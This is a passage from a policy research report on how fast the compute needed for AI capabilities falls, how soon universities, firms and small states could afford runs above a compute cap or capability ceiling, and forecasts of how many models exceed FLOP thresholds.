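The equation in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues treats software quality as the same for every developer in a given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects that laboratories differ in software quality, and that they decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work on a small scale. If the best laboratories can stay ahead with modest amounts of data, and weaker ones use the largest data sets, extra data will look less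 useful than it is and a researcher will credit software with gains that came from scale. If the best laboratories also use the most data, software progress will look slower than it is.

Whitfill suspects that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments with a fixed algorithm put the parameter for how quickly errors shrink with more data at around 0.37, but the study's own fit gave around 0.04. Because the estimate of progress is divided by this parameter, his first guess is that the study overstated progress by a factor of about nine. Applied to the yearly growth rate, that correction would reduce 2.8× to about 1.1×. He stresses that the two results could differ for many other reasons, and the original study attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether better software went with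 more data or less.

Mertens and colleagues confirm that the differences between laboratories are large. Among smaller models, some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. But their equation removes part of the bias by including a separate term for each major developer, and the resulting estimate is still about 3.5× a year. A correction as large as ninefold therefore looks unlikely. A smaller correction may still be needed, because the equation assumes that each developer's advantage stays constant over time. Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses how much compute to use with each method.

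### Where the savings come from

If the computation needed for a given capability fell 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of OpenAI's GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier. The Epoch AI essay calls this suspicious, because the two designs are not very different. Better data, stronger models to learn from, and methods that help only in large runs could each account for part of the gain that the design changes don't explain.

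Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of the two, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to identify pages that improve a model.

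Together, the two gains came to about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57× a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying 12 by 3.7 would give. This is the lowest of the recent estimates, and it may understate what larger runs gained. Several of the newer recipes exist mainly to keep very large runs stable, which these small runs did not need. The experiment also left out post-training and text written by other models. On the other hand, Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large model has the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

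Because they used only public recipes and public data, their result is close to the least that any competent follower could have gained without help from a stronger model. The leading companies buy or make better data. According to the Epoch AI essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding.

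Distillation can save far more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT for about 3% of BERT's training compute. Developers can also train a weaker model on explanations, worked problems and other text written by a stronger one. Microsoft trained its small Phi models on large amounts of such synthetic data, and Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft uses compute about 60 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, compared with only 2.3 times for DeepSeek.

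Part of this saving depends on how costs are counted, because the usual estimates leave out the cost of the teacher model, as DeepSeek's figure for V3 did. Leaving it out exaggerates progress for a frontier developer that first has to build the teacher, but is correct for a follower, because somebody else has already paid for it. Distillation can cheaply bring a student model close to its teacher's ability, but the student's developer can't expect the same method to take it well beyond. Companies can also refuse to sell access to their models, or withdraw it from customers who copy them.

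Distillation's contribution to the general trend is unclear. When Ho and colleagues (2025) added distilled models back to their data, the rate of progress fell only slightly, from about 6× to about 5×. But developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so both samples probably included some distilled models.

The remaining explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They built small language models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all the innovations was only 7.9 times as efficient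 as the baseline, so the gains overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at different sizes. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one step at a time. The transformer, introduced that year, is the design behind almost all current language models. To reach an easy performance target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the two curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the size of a typical notable training run in 2023, they estimate that the early transformer was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

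A later change in how developers split compute between model size and training data cut the compute needed by another 3.7-fold at that size. The other innovations counted contributed a combined 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, a factor of 6.5 below the earlier estimate. The Epoch AI essay gives the yearly rate from this work as 2.23× for runs of 10^23 FLOP, and the revised paper gives about 2.1×.

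Actors with little compute may have gained much less from better algorithms than the commonly cited rates suggest. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the roughly 32-fold gain from hardware over ten years. The measured rate also depends on the starting point. As transformers of one fixed modern design are scaled up, their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even without any new invention.

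This evidence has obvious weaknesses. The experiments used between about 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about large runs depend on extending the curves by four or five orders of magnitude, and a small error in slope becomes a large error over that range. Gundlach and colleagues varied the slope gap by 25% and found that the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain, but they agree that the exact totals could change. LSTMs may perform better with more careful tuning than anyone has given them at scale. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training and experiments with data.

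Mertens and colleagues found the largest savings among small models, which seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues asked how much better algorithms helped developers at each size of run, starting from the methods of 2012. Mertens and colleagues asked how small a run could match a score that larger models had already reached, and they counted the effects of better data, distillation and fine-tuning. A small actor may gain little from the next architecture but a great deal from a larger developer's model. The second effect is more troublesome for anyone enforcing a capability ceiling, because the actor can gain the ability without a large run.

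### The rate for a follower

The leader's rate is hard to measure, because that would require knowing what last year's methods could have achieved with this year's compute, and hardly anyone spends a large budget on old methods to find out. Mertens and colleagues offer the best indirect evidence. Between the start and end of their data, the training compute of the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold. Scale accounted for 77% of the top model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last, and growth in compute alone could explain the whole improvement at the top. Their data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new, so software may have contributed more since. Even so, a leader with a fixed budget probably gains much less from software than a follower does. Studies that centre on pre-training or leave out distilled models find 3× to 6× a year, which is a reasonable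 guide to the leader's rate.

Followers move faster for several reasons. They can distil from the leader's model, or from open models that come close to it. They know the goal is reachable, and they can learn roughly how to reach it from published work and the leader's former employees. They can also repeat small runs until the training method works, whereas a company racing to be first may settle for a wasteful run that finishes sooner.

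For a follower with access to a strong model's outputs, the most plausible range is 10× to 20× a year. Two forecasts made after Scher's study fall within it. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later some developer would match its benchmark score with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. A critic who thought the study's method unreliable predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenth. The critic added that a benchmark score would probably overstate the real gain in ability, so the lower end of the range seems more likely. A follower limited to published methods and public data would probably see a rate closer to the leader's 3× to 6× a year.

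None of these rates can last indefinitely. At 10× a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^16 in ten years, which a single H100 at full speed could do in about ten seconds. The fall must slow long before then, though no study gives a good estimate of when.

The faster rate also applies only to abilities that some model already has. If everyone obeyed a cap, there would be no model above the capability ceiling to copy, so the first actor to exceed that ceiling would have to improve its methods at roughly the leader's pace. Once that actor released its model or sold access to it, others could follow at the faster rate.

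## When mid-sized firms, universities and small states can afford it

An actor can break a compute cap, or pass a capability ceiling, once the price of the necessary training run has fallen to what the actor can spend. Suppose the run costs C today and the actor has a budget of B. Each year, chips deliver h times as much computation per dollar, and the compute needed falls by a factor of a. After t years the run costs

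C ÷ (h × a)^t

Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the crossing time T, the number of years until the actor can pay:

T = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(h × a)

Under a compute cap, a is 1. Under a capability ceiling, a cautious value for a is 3 if the follower has only published methods and public data, and 10 if it can learn from a stronger model's outputs.

The table uses C = $150 million, roughly the price of 10^26 FLOP at March 2026 rental rates, and h = 1.49, the central trend in chip prices up to 2025. The last three columns instead use h = 1, which means computation never gets cheaper. All figures are in years.

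| Budget | h = 1.49, a = 1 | h = 1.49, a = 3 | h = 1.49, a = 10 | h = 1, a = 1 | h = 1, a = 3 | h = 1, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 18.3 | 4.9 | 2.7 | never | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| $1 million | 12.6 | 3.3 | 1.9 | never | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| $10 million | 6.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | never | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| $50 million | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | never | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An actor with $1 million would wait more than twelve years to carry out 10^26 operations, but only two or three years to train a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP models. Budgets also matter much less under a capability ceiling. Having a tenth as much money delays an actor by almost six years under a fixed compute cap. Under a capability ceiling, the delay is a year and a half if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, and ten months if it falls 10×.

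The waits depend on the logarithm of the starting price, so they are not very sensitive to it. At the late November price of $205 million, every wait in the first column is nine months longer, and those in the next two columns are one to three months longer. If experiments and staff doubled the cost, the waits would be 1.7 years longer under a fixed cap and three to six months longer under a capability ceiling.

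If chips stopped getting cheaper, actors who could not already afford to exceed a fixed compute cap would need larger budgets to do so. A capability ceiling would last only slightly longer, since an actor with $1 million could exceed it after 2.2 years instead of 1.9 in the fastest case. The columns that assume flat chip prices also roughly describe a country that export controls cut off from newer chips.

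The formula assumes that budgets stay the same, so it probably overstates how long actors must wait before they can exceed a cap. If an actor's budget grows by a factor of g each year, the denominator includes g as well as h and a. With budgets growing 20% a year, the wait for an actor starting with $1 million under a fixed cap drops from 12.6 years to 8.6.

### What universities, states and firms can spend

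Most university researchers have far less than $100,000 to spend on a single run. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and some of the better equipped had four for weeks. Because 85% had no money for cloud computing, they depended on machines that their institution owned. Buying a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The survey recruited respondents through Twitter, chat groups and word of mouth, and most were doctoral students, so the figures describe what one project gets rather than what a university owns.

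Four A100s for four weeks provide about as much computation as $2,000 of rented H100 time. Papers from leading conferences on language processing suggest that little has changed since. Among the 2025 papers that reported a number of GPUs, only 11.7% used nine or more, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). Access was also very uneven in an earlier survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), where 15 participants, or 6.6%, had access to about 86% of all the GPUs that respondents reported, and one could use 3,000.

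Australian institutions have an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, mostly A100s, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). If a university with 1,000 users put 355 A100s on one training run at 40% of peak speed, the run would pass 10^24 FLOP in about nine months. Reaching 10^26 would take over 70 years. No university would take its GPUs away from a thousand researchers for nine months to train one language model, so even 10^24 FLOP is a theoretical limit. Researchers can also apply for time on national machines, but in the United States those at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of that time from 2014 to 2023, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

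States, including small ones, are in a better position. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus in September 2025. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200s, each containing a GPU of the H100's generation. The production run for the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, took about three months and over 6 million GPU-hours. At the rental price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, that would have cost about $14 million.

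The training speed gives a rough estimate of the compute. Each GPU processed about 723 tokens a second, and by a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token. Each GPU therefore performed about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, or 30% of an H100's peak, and the whole run took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Swiss public institutions have already trained a model with more than six times the compute that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed cap would allow, though less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

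At the same speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 91 million GPU-hours, or every GH200 in Alps for almost a year. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, has access to more than 20 million GPU-hours a year, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. The run would take its entire allocation for about four and a half years. A state that made such a run a national priority could rent or buy more chips, but a research programme that shares a machine with climate scientists and physicists cannot do it soon.

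Training costs vary widely among firms. EngGPT2, a small "sovereign" model, took about 250,000 GPU-hours to train, mostly on A100s, which *EngGPT2* (2026) prices at €500,000. Start-ups whose main business is building models spend far more. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $9.5 million at the March 2026 GPU rent and 40% utilisation.

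The table below applies the formula to each of these, counting a euro as a dollar. It uses the value of the compute as the actor's budget and assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at 49% a year. The waits are again in years, for 10^26 FLOP.

| Actor and compute | Value of the compute | Fixed cap | Same capability, 3× a year | Same capability, 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic project: four A100s for four weeks | $2,000 | 28 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
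| Small model: EngGPT2 | €500,000 | 14 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| University: 355 A100s for a year | $2.3 million | 10.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Start-up: Kimi K2.5 | $9.5 million | 6.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| National model: Apertus | $14 million | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| National programme: Swiss AI Initiative for a year | $47 million | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

It would take ordinary academic groups a generation to afford a training run above a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP, and whole universities about a decade, but well-funded start-ups and national programmes could do so in three to seven years. The estimates for start-ups are probably too long, because a company could raise more than it spent on one model. Moonshot and Switzerland have already exceeded a lower cap of 10^24 FLOP, and anyone with about $2 million and the necessary expertise could do so today.

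### A forecast from 2024, tested

Scharre (2024) made the same kind of calculation in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. He assumed that price-performance doubles every 2.1 years (h = 1.39) and that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months (a = 2.7). On these assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $30 million in 2029. Training a model as capable as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024 would cost around $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028.

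He concluded that the price of the training run itself would stay in the tens of millions of dollars through the 2020s, so fairly few actors would be able to reach the threshold. But even very expensive capabilities would spread quickly. He projected that an equivalent of a frontier model costing $1.5 billion in 2026 would cost $30 million in 2029 and $2 million in 2031.

Scharre's forecast for hardware has not held up so far. On his trend, a 10^26 FLOP run should cost about $80 million in 2026, but renting H100s for such a run cost about $160 million in March and $205 million in late November. The comparison is inexact because Scharre used 2022 dollars and started from an estimate of GPT-4's training cost. Still, a newcomer in 2026 pays at least as much for a fixed number of operations as Scharre expected in 2024.

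The capability forecast is harder to check because it requires an example of what 10^26 FLOP could do with early-2024 methods. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, can serve as one. Its training used an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to about 9 × 10^25 FLOP with early-2024 methods, assuming a year of software progress at Scharre's rate. The model scores 142.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of performance on many benchmarks.

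DeepSeek matched that score in May 2025 with a new version of its R1 model, which scores 142.2 and took about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That run would cost about $6.5 million at the March 2026 rent. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed in December with 146.5, for about $7 million, and Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 with 148.2, for about $9.5 million. Scharre's figure of $10 million by 2026 was about right, and arguably half a year late. He overestimated progress in chips but underestimated progress in software, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

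If these estimates are correct, his figure for 2028 also looks too late. At the March 2026 rent and 40% utilisation, $1 million buys about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a sixth of what R1 took. Even if the compute needed fell by only 3× a year and chip prices did not improve, a follower would close that gap by early 2027.

These comparisons depend on compute estimates of varying quality. Epoch AI rates its figure for R1 as "confident" and those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 as "likely". Kimi K2.5 also scores about the same as Grok 4, which xAI released half a year earlier using an estimated 86 times as much compute, but Epoch AI calls the Grok 4 figure "speculative". The index scores have wide margins too, with an interval of 145.1 to 154.6 for Kimi K2.5.

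Although the price had fallen enough for many firms to afford it, none of the developers that passed this test was a university or a mid-sized firm. DeepSeek and Moonshot specialise in building models and could already run large clusters. Universities have taken part as partners. For example, Epoch AI lists Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Z.ai as developers of GLM-4.6, which took an estimated 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

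### How soon others catch up

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, provide a separate check on how quickly capabilities spread. For each important open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between its release and the earlier date when a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The newest entries are Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, 175 days behind on 1 December.

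Other measurements give similar answers:

- Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index.
- Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.
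- The UK's AI Security Institute finds that the best Chinese open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports.
- For cyberattack and defence skills, which matter more to a government than general test scores, the gap is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

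The true gap is probably somewhat longer. Companies may have had stronger models in private before they sold them, as Raschka notes, and training for the tests may inflate the followers' scores. Doubling the figures would still give a lag of about a year at most.

In 2024, Scharre thought that export controls would leave Chinese developers two to three years behind in the capabilities they could afford, if the controls worked perfectly and software progress stayed widely available. The measured gap is a few months. Part of the reason is surely that the controls did not work perfectly, since Scharre described smuggling and renting chips abroad as ways around them. Followers also seem to have cut the compute they need faster than he assumed.

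The crossing time shows when an actor can afford to train a model, while the lag shows when somebody publishes one. After publication, every university and small state can have the capability without training anything, so the academic group's four-year wait in the table above shrinks to a few months. Scharre expected this too, arguing that as the price of a capability falls, it becomes more likely that at least one of the actors able to afford it will give the model away. His example is the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose first version cost about $600,000 to train.

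The first actor to pass a capability ceiling and release a model therefore matters more than the number of actors who could afford to pass it. Until an actor releases such a model, the longer crossing times apply.

Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it to users lists at least 64 AI chips. On the benchmark index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the best open model overall, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below. Someone without a data centre could use a hosted copy, but the host would know about the use and could refuse it.

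### What money does not buy

As Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, having enough money for the chip-hours does not guarantee a good model. The Swiss experience illustrates the problems a well-funded newcomer can face.

At the scale of Apertus, up to 4,096 GPUs had to work together for weeks, and the early runs were erratic. Coles and colleagues traced part of the trouble to network software that sent urgent control messages through the same congested channel as everything else. Machines kept crashing because of a Linux kernel bug that had been reported and patched in 2022 but was still in the newest version approved for Alps. A fault in Nvidia's compiler made large jobs almost certain to fail when they started. Training data arrived too slowly until the team moved it to faster storage. The paper's co-authors include engineers from Nvidia and from HPE, which built Alps, and a small firm might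 not get such help.

Once they had solved these problems, a run on 4,096 GPUs kept about 80% of the efficiency of a small one. Others will not have to repeat much of this work, because the fixes went into later versions of public software. The Swiss centre is also building tools that detect faulty machines before a run begins. Later newcomers using the same chips will face shorter delays from such problems.

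Poor engineering also raises the cost of training. EngGPT2's developers averaged 21% of their chips' peak speed and spent €500,000 on 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about five times as much per operation as an H100 costs at 40% utilisation. Older chips account for part of the difference. Khandelwal and colleagues found that standard settings trained models about six times more slowly than the chips' peak speeds implied, and that careful tuning made training 4.3 times faster on average. In one case, four A100s could repeat in 18 days a run that had originally taken 64 GPUs three days, using about a third of the GPU time.

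A fivefold penalty for inefficiency delays a team's crossing by four years under a fixed cap. Under a capability ceiling, the delay is only 13 months if software efficiency improves 3× a year and seven months if it improves 10× a year, because better software eventually makes up for the team's inefficiency.

The final run is also a small part of what a team has to do. The Swiss programme allocated 9 million GPU-hours to developing Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, but the training runs it logged used about 2 million, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The gap overstates the compute used for experiments because it includes post-training, tests and idle reservations, and because some phases are missing from the log. Even so, a budget for one run would not have been enough. However, the logged runs took only about a third as many hours as the original 70-billion-parameter run because the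 team started from the earlier Apertus models. Others can do the same with any open-weight model.

Access to a large connected cluster is a separate barrier. In a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of academics said their institution's cluster could not spread one job over several machines. Those universities might own hundreds of GPUs and still be unable to train a large model. Some respondents waited two or three days for GPUs, and one in Oman said GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East. Even a run of 10^24 FLOP needs hundreds of closely linked H100s for months, which a newcomer would have struggled to rent during the 2026 shortage.

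A large run was possible on Alps because its operators could reassign machines from other work when a deadline approached. Most public computing centres divide their time among many small projects, and giving one project a third or more of a system for three months is as much a political decision as a technical one.

Data is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The Apertus team downloaded most of its text from established archives, and the finished collection took up about 63 terabytes. Once the team had found the right settings, a single four-GPU machine converted the text into tokens in about 60 hours. Preparing data for post-training needed more judgement. Volunteers labelled a sample of the instruction data by hand, and the team used those labels to choose a model to label the rest. It chose an open model from Alibaba based on Qwen3-32B. A team that can't afford thousands of hours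 of expert labelling can often use a model that someone else has paid to train instead.

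## How many models pass a threshold, counted and forecast

Many actors that could afford a large training run never attempt one, while a few companies carry out dozens. A government therefore needs a count of models as well as a list of budgets to estimate how many runs will exceed a given size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that count up to 2028, starting from the world's supply of computation.

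### From a stock of chips to a number of models

Kumar and Manning first project how much computation the world will use for AI, using a weighted average of two growth rates. The total training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3× a year from 2017 to 2023. The researcher Romeo Dean forecast growth of 3.4× a year, made up of 1.35× more chips, 1.65× more performance per chip, and a 1.5× rise in the share of that capacity that companies use. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, a choice they call subjective, and get about 4.1× a year.

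They then assume that training models for release takes 40% of this computation in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running finished models and to research experiments. The split is uncertain, and another Epoch AI model puts training at 90% in 2025 and 70% afterwards, perhaps because its training share includes experiments.

What remains is to divide the training compute among runs of different sizes. Let m be the size of a run as a fraction of the largest run that year. In every year from 2017 to 2023, the share of training compute that went to runs of size m or smaller was roughly

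A(m) = m^k

with k between about 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, runs between a tenth of the largest and the largest itself take 90% of the compute, and runs between a hundredth and a tenth take 9%.

The rule gives sizes in FLOP only once the size of the largest run is known. In 2023 the largest was Google's Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 37% of the total of 1.35 × 10^26. For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning draw the largest run's share at random between 5% and 50%, leaning towards the low end because they expect more developers to train at the largest scale. A program then picks runs of random size within each band until they use up the band's compute, and counts how many exceed each threshold. The table gives the median cumulative count from 1,000 repetitions, with the 90% range in brackets.

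| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

In the median forecast, the number of models that pass 10^25 FLOP each year rises from 22 in 2025 to 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. Growth in the total is still slower than exponential, since the total almost doubles in 2025 but rises by only 41% in 2028.

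The ranges cover only the uncertainty that Kumar and Manning built into the simulation. When they changed one assumption at a time, the 2028 median ranged from 137 to 359 for 10^25 FLOP and from 64 to 113 for 10^26. Both highest figures came from giving smaller runs a larger share of the compute, which may correct for small models missing from the database.

When the method was run for 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell inside its 90% range. For 2023, it gave 22 models above 10^24 FLOP, with a range of 13 to 44, and the database had 19. This is weaker support than it seems, because the method was fitted to data from the same years.

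Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on investment instead. In its forecast, investment in the largest training cluster triples each year until it reaches $200 billion in 2030, and the number of notable models released each year grows by 18%. The median is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. A year later, Epoch AI's figure is 80 and Kumar and Manning's is 47. Epoch AI's reaches 235 by 2030. If investment stalls at $30 billion and only about three models a year come near the largest run, the 2030 figure is 61. If investment reaches $1 trillion and many developers share in it, the figure is 528. Since both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, their agreement about 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

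### Thresholds that move with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also count new models by how close they come to the largest run to date. In their median forecast, about 14 to 16 new models a year come within a factor of ten of it, with a 90% range of 6 to 35, and the number barely changes from 2025 to 2028. The median is 6 to 8 a year within a factor of about three, and 20 to 24 within a factor of about thirty.

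A little arithmetic explains why these counts stay flat. Call the year's total training compute T and the largest run M. With k at 1, runs between M ÷ 10 and M share 0.9 × T and have a typical size of M ÷ √10, so their number is roughly

N ≈ 0.9 × T ÷ (M ÷ √10) ≈ 2.8 × T ÷ M

When total training compute and the compute used by the largest run grow at the same rate, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest stays the same. It depends only on how concentrated training is. The number is about 6 if the largest run takes half of all training compute and about 57 if it takes 5%. The actual numbers were 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

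A relative threshold gives a regulator a fairly steady number of models to examine. It can't work as a cap, because it rises whenever the leading developer trains a larger model.

Under a fixed cap, M would stay at the limit while T kept growing, so N, the number of runs just below the limit, would grow as fast as T. At Kumar and Manning's rates, N could grow three- to fourfold each year. Developers would probably move much of the compute into experiments and running models, which would slow the growth, but nobody has forecast by how much. Kumar and Manning's forecast and Epoch AI's both extrapolate from years without a cap, and Epoch AI's leaves out any effect of regulation on the number of models, so they are better read as estimates of how many runs a cap would have to prevent. For a cap of 10^26 FLOP starting in January 2027, Kumar and Manning's median implies 57 runs to prevent in the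 first two years.

### The count so far

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers announced about two more a month during 2024, and by June 2025 there were over 30, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Epoch AI also publishes a list that names 33. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. The midpoint is 34, so the forecast was almost exactly right. This is a weak test, since Epoch AI's count was already 30 when Kumar and Manning published in April 2025. The forecast may even be low, because Epoch AI names another 22 models that it thinks fell short of 10^25 FLOP but can't rule out.

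The forecasts look high at the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The list has two models above it, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch AI labels the second figure speculative. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, and GPT-5, with about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, is very close to the threshold. That makes three or four known models by the end of 2025, compared with median forecasts of 7 from Kumar and Manning and about 10 from Epoch AI.

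Secrecy could explain part of the gap. Eight models on the list have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of them may have passed 10^26 FLOP. But the evidence at the next threshold, 10^27 FLOP, also suggests slower growth in the largest runs. An Epoch AI summary page that links to polling data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, although their range includes zero.

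Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that very large models are scarce partly because AI companies have spent heavily on experiments to find better training methods before committing to long runs. Grok 4's lack of a clear advantage over smaller rivals also gave other companies little reason to copy its scale. Both forecasts are based on trends from years when developers improved models mostly by making pre-training larger.

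Epoch AI's list of named models stops in mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in the coming months. That expectation fits Kumar and Manning's median of 32 new models for the year, but it is not a count.

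The forecasts are most likely to be too low for thresholds that have fallen far below the largest training runs, such as 10^23 FLOP. Two models had passed that threshold in 2017, five by 2020 and 32 by 2022. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted 127 by October 2024, plus 94 more that had probably passed it. By May 2025 the total was at least 324, but only 84 were in the notable-models database with a compute estimate. A model can qualify for that database by, for example, setting a record, attracting a thousand citations or costing over $1 million to train, and small models often do none of these.

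In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 10^25 FLOP will be about as far behind the largest runs at the end of 2028 as 10^23 was in 2025. If the database misses the same share of models then as it did at 10^23, the true number above the threshold would be nearly four times their forecast of 165, or over 600. That is probably too high, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs a hundred times as much as one of 10^23, so fewer developers will train one. The undercount will also be smaller if the largest runs stay near the size of Grok 4, because 10^25 FLOP will then be closer to them.

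### The developers behind the models

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers in four countries.

| Developer | Country | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
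| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Z.ai | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. Inflection, Huawei and Aramco are on the list only because of models at or within about 10% of the threshold. If those estimates are slightly too high, the number of developers drops to nine, in three countries. Errors of that size are common. When Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, the result is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Other errors could add developers, since the 22 doubtful models include Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Only two or three developers, all American, are known to have models above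 10^26 FLOP.

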